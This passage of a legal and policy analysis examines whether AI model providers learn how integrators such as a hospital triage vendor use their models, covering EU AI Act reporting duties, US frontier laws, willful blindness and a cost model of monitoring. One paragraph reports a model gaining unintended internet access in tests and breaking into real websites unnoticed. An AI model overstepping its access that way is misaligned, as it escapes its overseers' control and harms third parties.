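The threshold is only indicative, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, because the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of a fixed amount instead. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives that amount as 10²³ calculations for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

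The triage integrator would be far below the threshold. If its 5,000 corrected notes had 500 tokens each and it trained on them three times, it would use 7.5 million tokens, about one two-millionth of the original training for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Cursor's figure for Composer 2 implies that Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the base model's, which is nine times the threshold.

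A modifier above the threshold must document its changes for regulators and for companies that build on the modified model, but it does not have to send that documentation to the original provider.

### Who has to inform whom

| Article | Who informs whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(b) | Model provider informs companies that build on its model | What the model can and can't do |
| 25(4) | Model supplier assists the system provider under a written agreement | Whatever the system provider needs to comply |
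| 26(5) | Deployer informs the system provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incidents |
| 72 | System provider collects data, partly from deployers | How the system performs |
| 73 | System provider informs national authorities | Serious incidents |
| 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk informs the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents |

None of these articles requires a deployer or an integrator to report to a separate model provider. Article 53 also doesn't require the model provider to find out who its customers are. The provider could probably publish most of the required documents on its website without knowing who reads them.

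Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring integrators and model providers to discuss how the model will be used. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explicitly added AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement and made breaches punishable by fines. An integrator that asks for an agreement tailored to triage would reveal what it is building. But a provider with thousands of customers could put a standard clause in everyone's terms and learn nothing about how they use the model. It's also unclear who would have to sign when the integrator buys through Bedrock, since both AWS and Anthropic could count as the supplier.

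The deployer's duty is stronger. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must "immediately inform first the provider", which here means the integrator. The hospital must also stop using the software if it has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when used as instructed. Anthropic might then see slightly fewer requests from the integrator's account without being told why.

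The hospital will know how to contact the system provider, because the Act requires the provider to put its name and address on the product or its documents. The Act has no similar labelling rule for the model inside the system.

Article 72 requires the integrator to monitor its product after sale, using data that "may be provided by deployers", according to *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The integrator could choose to pass what it learns to Anthropic, but the plan exists to check the integrator's product.

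The most useful information about dependence may come from Article 27, which requires a public hospital to assess a high-risk triage system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the process in which the hospital will use the system, how often it will do so, whom the system may affect, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. This covers much of what the API doesn't show, but the hospital sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, and not to Anthropic.

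The one clear case in which a customer must by law report to the company that trained the model is when that company also sells the finished product. If Anthropic sold the triage software itself, the hospital would have to report incidents to Anthropic as the system provider. The 2026 amendments put many such products under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but AI in medical devices stays with national authorities.

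### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They left the duties of model providers in place. Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the article on fines did not begin to apply in 2025.

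The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in Articles 25 to 27 until 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, such as triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Triage software may fall into both groups, in which case it probably has to meet the earlier date.

Articles 72 and 73 belong to Chapter 9, as ai-act-law.eu's *Chapter 9 Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* shows. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter 3, so the two articles have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

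If the integrator launches its software before the high-risk rules start, the rules apply only once the integrator significantly changes the software's design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change, which is important for software whose model provider retires models every year or two.

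### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the AI caused them directly or indirectly.

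The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to do this, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies following the Code report details such as the dates and the resulting harm "to the best of the provider's knowledge". The provider may know little about these details if its model is sold through an integrator.

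Providers that sign the Code are expected to check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents. They are also expected to tell integrators, users and others where to report one. A hospital that knows which model it uses can then report an incident to the provider, but the Code doesn't require the hospital to do so, because it binds only the companies that sign it.

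There is a good argument for sending the hospital's report to the integrator first. A nurse usually can't tell whether the model, the integrator's code or a mistyped note caused a bad result, but the integrator can investigate all three. If every hospital also wrote to the model provider, the provider's staff would receive many complaints about faults in other companies' code.

This arrangement is weak when one model causes the same fault in many products. Each integrator might fix its own software, and none would have to warn the company that could fix the model. The Act's two-day deadline for widespread infringements may not help. One of the definitions quoted in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidance on serious incidents, covers unlawful acts in at least three member states "committed by the same operator". Five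 integrators in different countries are separate operators, even if they all use Claude.

The Commission is better placed to connect such cases. National authorities must notify it immediately of any serious incident, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. It could then ask the model provider for an explanation. Both steps require a record of which model each product used. A high-risk system's technical documentation should cover any pre-trained model the integrator built on, but an authority may have to ask for that documentation before it can compare cases.

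### A missed chest pain in 2028

Suppose that in March 2028 a man arrives at an EU hospital with chest pain. Claude's summary doesn't mention the pain, the triage software puts him near the back of the queue, and he dies before a doctor sees him. Suppose also that the high-risk duties apply to the software and that it isn't a medical device.

| Time | What happens under the Act | What Anthropic learns |
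|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The hospital links the death to the software and immediately informs the integrator, then any distributor and the authority | Nothing |
| Day 1 | If the integrator hasn't answered within 24 hours, the hospital takes over its reporting duties | Nothing |
| By day 10 | The integrator reports the death to the authority and investigates | Whatever the integrator decides to ask or tell it |
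| Within 7 days of that report | The authority takes appropriate measures, having notified the Commission | Possibly something, if officials ask about the model |

The 24-hour limit comes from the Commission's draft guidance. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives a general deadline of 15 days after the system provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Act shortens this to 10 days if someone dies.

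Anthropic is most likely to hear about the death during the investigation. The integrator might send the same note to Claude again and get a summary that mentions the chest pain, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. The integrator would then have a reason to ask Anthropic for help, and its written agreement should specify what help it can expect. But if the original summary had included "possible cardiac symptoms" and the code had missed that phrase, the integrator could add it to its list and close the case without contacting Anthropic.

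Delay would make the investigation harder. The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Anthropic keeps ordinary text for 30 days, or not at all under some terms. If the man's family complained after two months, the hospital might still have a record of the queue when Anthropic no longer had the request.

If Anthropic did learn of the death and Claude's role in it, Article 55 would probably require it to report to the AI Office. Under the Code, its first report about a death would be due within 10 days. The Commission could then receive reports of the same incident from both the national authority and Anthropic, which would help officials see that the model was involved.

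If the software is a medical device, the integrator would instead report the death under the EU's device rules, and its Article 73 duty would cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Those device reports also go to authorities rather than to the company that trained the model.

### Frontier laws in US states

US state laws on the most capable ("frontier") models put reporting duties on developers. California's law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. The report argued for adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. It also suggested that policymakers could decide whom a rule covers by downstream impact, such as the number of users, as well as by computing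 power.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report to the office, but the law doesn't require customers to report to it or to the developer.

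The man's death in the emergency queue would almost certainly not count under SB 53, even if a wrong summary in an ordinary product caused it. The law is about catastrophic harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and events like a model escaping its developer's control and causing injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require customers to report to the developers. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers, so it is unlikely to require a hospital to report to its model provider.

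These laws therefore have much the same gap as Article 55. A developer has to report what it discovers, but the companies most likely to see harm first don't have to tell the developer. Bommasani and colleagues had named downstream impacts as an area where the public lacks information, and a developer that sells through integrators can lack that information too.

### The proposed identification rule for cloud customers

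In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their resellers abroad to verify the identity of foreign customers. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal drew partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The department apparently never finalized the rule.

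Model providers would have learned little from the rule even if it had been finalized. It covered companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and it isn't clear that selling answers through an API would have counted. Customers would have given their name, address and payment details to the cloud company, and the report about training would have gone to the government. A US hospital that bought triage software wouldn't have had to identify itself to anyone under the rule.

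### What medical device reporting does differently

US hospitals must already report some problems with medical devices to the manufacturer. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then generally has 30 days to send its own report to the FDA.

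This system gives the manufacturer information it couldn't get from the device. For example, a hospital can report that a patient died after an infusion pump delivered a dose, when the pump may have recorded only the dose. The manufacturer can compare reports from many hospitals to look for a common fault. The system depends on staff noticing that a device may be to blame, so it probably misses many cases in which the patient was already very ill.

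If the FDA treated the triage software as a device, the integrator would be the manufacturer and would receive the hospital's report. Anthropic would most likely be only a supplier, because Claude is a general-purpose model, not a medical product. The integrator might ask Anthropic about the fault while investigating it, but the hospital would have to report only to the integrator and the FDA.

A similar duty for AI could require integrators to pass on reports of serious incidents to the model provider when they have reason to think the model contributed. Integrators already know which model they use, so the hospital wouldn't have to find out. They could leave out the patient's name and still report that a summary omitted chest pain and that software used the summary to order a queue. Integrators might object that they would be giving a list of their product's failures to a supplier that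 might later compete with them.

EU financial law requires firms to record their dependence on technology suppliers before any incident occurs. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks and other financial firms keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. They mark the contracts that support critical or important functions, list important subcontractors, and assess how hard a supplier would be to replace. If a bank's payment checks ran on software that used Claude, a well-kept register could show that the bank depended on Anthropic and what would happen if Claude became unavailable. The bank makes its register available to financial supervisors but doesn't have to send Anthropic a copy.

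## Do providers have reasons not to look?

A model provider learns little from its customers through the reporting laws, so what it knows about critical use depends largely on how hard it looks. Looking costs money and can drive customers away. It can also create a record that the provider knew of a danger and failed to stop it. A critic could reasonably suspect that providers prefer not to know. Lawyers call an extreme form of that preference willful blindness.

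### What counts as willful blindness

The leading US definition comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its looks. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He found no relevant patent, and Pentalpha began selling.

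The law required Pentalpha to know that its buyers would infringe a patent. The Court let willful blindness stand in for that knowledge if a defendant

1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too weak. Pentalpha still lost, largely because it had withheld information from its lawyer. According to the law firm Finnegan, the Court saw plausible deniability as the only possible motive for withholding it. The Court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). It's uncertain how far the doctrine would apply to a lawsuit about a patient's death.

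| State of mind | What it might look like in the triage case |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Anthropic has no reason to suspect that the summaries order a queue |
| Negligence | A complaint should have told Anthropic that no nurse reviews the queue, but nobody there realised |
| Recklessness | Anthropic knows of a serious risk that no nurse reviews it, and carries on |
| Willful blindness | Anthropic's staff are almost sure that no nurse reviews it, and cancel a call to the integrator so that nobody can confirm it |
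| Privacy promise | Anthropic deletes the notes because the integrator asked for zero data retention (ZDR) |

When a provider chooses to make a privacy promise, such as zero data retention (ZDR), it also prevents itself from learning some things. But a provider that offers ZDR to every approved hospital usually doesn't suspect any particular one, and the hospitals have their own reasons for wanting it. It would be different if staff already suspected one integrator and moved it to ZDR so that they could no longer see its text.

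A provider with 10,000 business customers can be almost certain that some of them skip a required review. That general belief probably doesn't amount to willful blindness, because a court would ask what the provider believed about the customer whose product caused the harm.

### Where liability depends on knowledge

Knowing about misuse creates less liability in the United States than a company might expect. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting ISIS, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and did too little about it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. It also found that the family had identified no duty to cut off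 customers after discovering that they were using a service for illicit ends.

At the hearing, Justice Clarence Thomas asked about a man who lends a gun to a criminal friend, "not knowing and not wanting to know" what the friend will do with it. Twitter's lawyer thought this would not be aiding and abetting, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

In two years, the internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded $1 billion to Sony and other music companies, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff must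 show that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026).

Both rulings have limits. *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism law, and *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the ruling "narrow in important respects". The Cox ruling concerns copyright, though *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, identifies potential implications for generative AI. A patient's family would more likely sue for negligence. A note in Anthropic's files that no nurse reviewed the queue would then help show that Anthropic could have foreseen the harm. Having no such note would protect Anthropic less than it might seem, because negligence also covers what a company should have known.

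The EU's Digital Services Act ties liability to knowledge more directly. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, is exempt from liability for illegal content if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge. A service doesn't lose the exemption just because it checks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, but it can lose it if it finds some and doesn't act quickly.

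Lawyers disagree about whether these rules apply to model APIs. A provider that stores a customer's files looks like a host. But the model writes the answer, so the answer is hard to describe as information the user provided, and under ZDR the provider stores almost nothing. The question matters more for defamatory text than for triage, because a summary that omits chest pain is dangerous but isn't illegal content.

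### Where knowledge doesn't matter

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company knew of the defect or was careless.

In the triage case, the integrator would be the manufacturer. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in it made the whole product defective, and the directive counts digital services that a product needs to work as components. Claude would probably qualify as one, although no court has yet had a chance to decide. If the integrator's code had missed the phrase "possible cardiac symptoms", Anthropic could reply that the integrator's design was at fault.

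Not looking gives a company little protection here. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance is no defence. Deleting logs might help the company slightly, because a court can only order it to disclose evidence it has. But the court can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively hard to prove.

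### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to monitor a group of customers for a year. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

- *q* is the chance of a harmful use.
- *H* is the loss that the provider would bear from it.
- *a* is the share of that loss that looking would avert.
- *D* is the extra liability for harm the provider knew about and didn't prevent.
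- *c* is the cost of looking, including lost customers.

If the provider doesn't look, its expected loss is *qH*. If it looks, it pays *c* and still expects to lose *q*(1 − *a*)(*H* + *D*). Looking therefore pays when

q[aH − (1 − a)D] > c

With q = 0.02, H = $50 million, a = 0.6 and D = $40 million, the left side is

0.02 × (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40) = 0.02 × 14 = 0.28

or $0.28 million. The result depends heavily on *D* and *c*:

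| Extra liability *D* | Left side | Does looking pay if *c* is $0.1m? | If *c* is $0.5m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.60m | Yes | Yes |
| $40m | $0.28m | Yes | No |
| $75m | $0 | No | No |
| $100m | −$0.20m | No | No |

If *D* exceeds $75 million, the provider loses money by looking, even if looking costs nothing. Under strict product liability, *D* is close to zero, so the first row applies. Even then, the provider won't look if doing so costs more than $0.6 million, so the cost of losing customers can be enough to deter it.

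A provider also has less reason to look if someone else bears the loss. Anthropic's terms may require the integrator to pay any judgment against Anthropic. If that reduced *H* to $10 million, the left side would fall to −$0.2 million, although the patient's injury would be just as serious. The US rulings have a mixed effect because they reduce both the penalty for knowing and the liability that looking could help a provider avoid.

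The doctrine of willful blindness, however, gives providers a reason to look, because a court may treat a failure to look as knowledge. If the chance of that were 25%, a provider that didn't look would also bear some of *D*, and the left side would rise from $0.28 million to $0.48 million.

The formula probably overstates the case against monitoring, because it adds *D* to all the harm that monitoring fails to prevent. Monitoring would miss some of that harm, so the provider couldn't have known about it. If monitoring missed half of the remaining harm, the left side would be $0.44 million.

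### Anthropic's retention rule as a test

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is the clearest case of a provider choosing to look despite visible harm to its business. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, the company said the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers' reactions support the claim, though a company has an interest in describing its safety measures as a sacrifice. Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 by 10 June, the day after the rule began, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

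OpenAI then declined to follow, and previewed its alternative on 19 August. A source told Reuters the next day that Anthropic had been working on customer-held logs for months with more than 100 customers, and Anthropic announced them on 1 September. Customers' objections therefore probably mattered more to Anthropic's decision than OpenAI's announcement, though OpenAI may have affected the timing.

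Willing's headline overstates the retreat. The Stack points out that customers who switch to the new system must still store data for Anthropic's software to monitor. In the model's terms, Anthropic lowered *c* and kept much of *a*. It may also have lowered *D*, because flags go to the customer and Anthropic's own staff would know less about what customers did. That would suit a company that preferred not to know, but Anthropic's explanation, that regulated customers wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, fits the evidence at least as well.

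The model can also explain why a provider would search hard for hackers but not for missing nurses. A cyberattack using its newest model could cause the provider large losses, whereas the integrator would bear much of the loss from a badly run queue. But a provider that simply put the worst dangers first might behave the same way.

### Why providers look anyway

Providers have several commercial reasons to watch their traffic. Monitoring lets them warn customers about stolen credentials, which customers will value. Anthropic, quoted by PYMNTS, hoped that retained data would also help it "identify and reduce false positives", which annoy paying customers. Usage studies help a provider decide which products to build. Monitoring can also protect the model, as when OpenAI traced the accounts that were trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. A provider that finds a customer's dangerous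 product before journalists do can avoid some bad publicity.

Providers also look in at least one area where finding something creates work for them. US law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material that they find but doesn't require them to search for it, so a company could avoid the duty by not searching. Anthropic scans uploads to its own services, and for the first half of 2026 it lists 12,614 reports from matches with known material and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes other misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026.

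These examples are evidence against a general policy of not knowing. They are weak evidence about critical work, though, because both concern people whom almost any company would want to remove. If Anthropic searched for emergency queues with no human review, it would find hospitals that pay their bills and mean no harm, and would then have to decide what to do about them.

### Telling avoidance from oversight

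The suspicion that providers choose not to know how customers use their models rests mostly on two practices. Providers usually sell access without asking what it is for, and they require human review without checking that it happens. Both practices would help a company that wanted to be paid for high-stakes work without being held responsible for it.

Both also have innocent explanations. A form that asks about purpose slows down sign-ups, and customers can give false answers. Many customers consider their product plans secret. Hospitals can supervise nurses better than Anthropic can.

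Companies also miss things they would have wanted to find. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that safety classifiers had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors chat with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company then raised its published estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". A company protecting its deniability would be unlikely to publish a higher estimate.

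A provider that keeps records may not read them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times in tests, and broke into real websites in three incidents, before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic began to review the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. These were Anthropic's own tests, not customer traffic, but they show that a provider can hold evidence of a problem for months without noticing it.

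Better evidence would come from inside the companies, such as an emailed instruction to staff not to ask a customer about its product or not to write down the answer, or a record of managers stopping an inquiry just as it began to confirm a suspicion. Either would resemble Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer. No public evidence shows a provider doing anything close to this.

Outsiders can still watch how providers respond when liability changes. If a provider started asking its European customers, but not its American ones, what their products do after 9 December, that would suggest it hadn't asked before more because of legal risk than because of privacy or cost. However, the EU's AI Act could prompt the same questions.

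### Safe harbours and duties to ask

One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that a company doesn't become liable merely because it looked. In 1991 a federal court decided that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Together, the decisions gave online services a legal reason not to review what users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects good-faith moderation. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes.

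In the illustrative model, a safe harbour would reduce *D* to zero and raise the left side from $0.28 million to $0.6 million. A carelessly drafted safe harbour would also protect a provider that found an unreviewed emergency queue and did nothing. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only providers that act on a finding within a set time, for example by warning the integrator.

A safe harbour doesn't help if looking is too expensive because it drives customers away. A duty to ask might help, because it would bind every provider. If $0.4 million of a $0.5 million cost *c* came from customers who would leave for a competitor that asked fewer questions, a common rule could reduce *c* to about $0.1 million, and looking would pay even with *D* at $40 million. Some customers would probably switch to open-weight models instead, where no provider would question them.

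The duty could be as modest as requiring a provider to ask each business customer once a year whether its product affects health, safety or access to essential services, whether a person reviews the output, and what would happen if the model stopped. The provider wouldn't have to read any prompts, so ZDR customers could answer too. The triage integrator might answer carelessly or lie, and resellers would have to pass the questions on. An honest answer would give Anthropic knowledge that a plaintiff could later use against it, so lawmakers would have good reason to combine the duty with a safe harbour.
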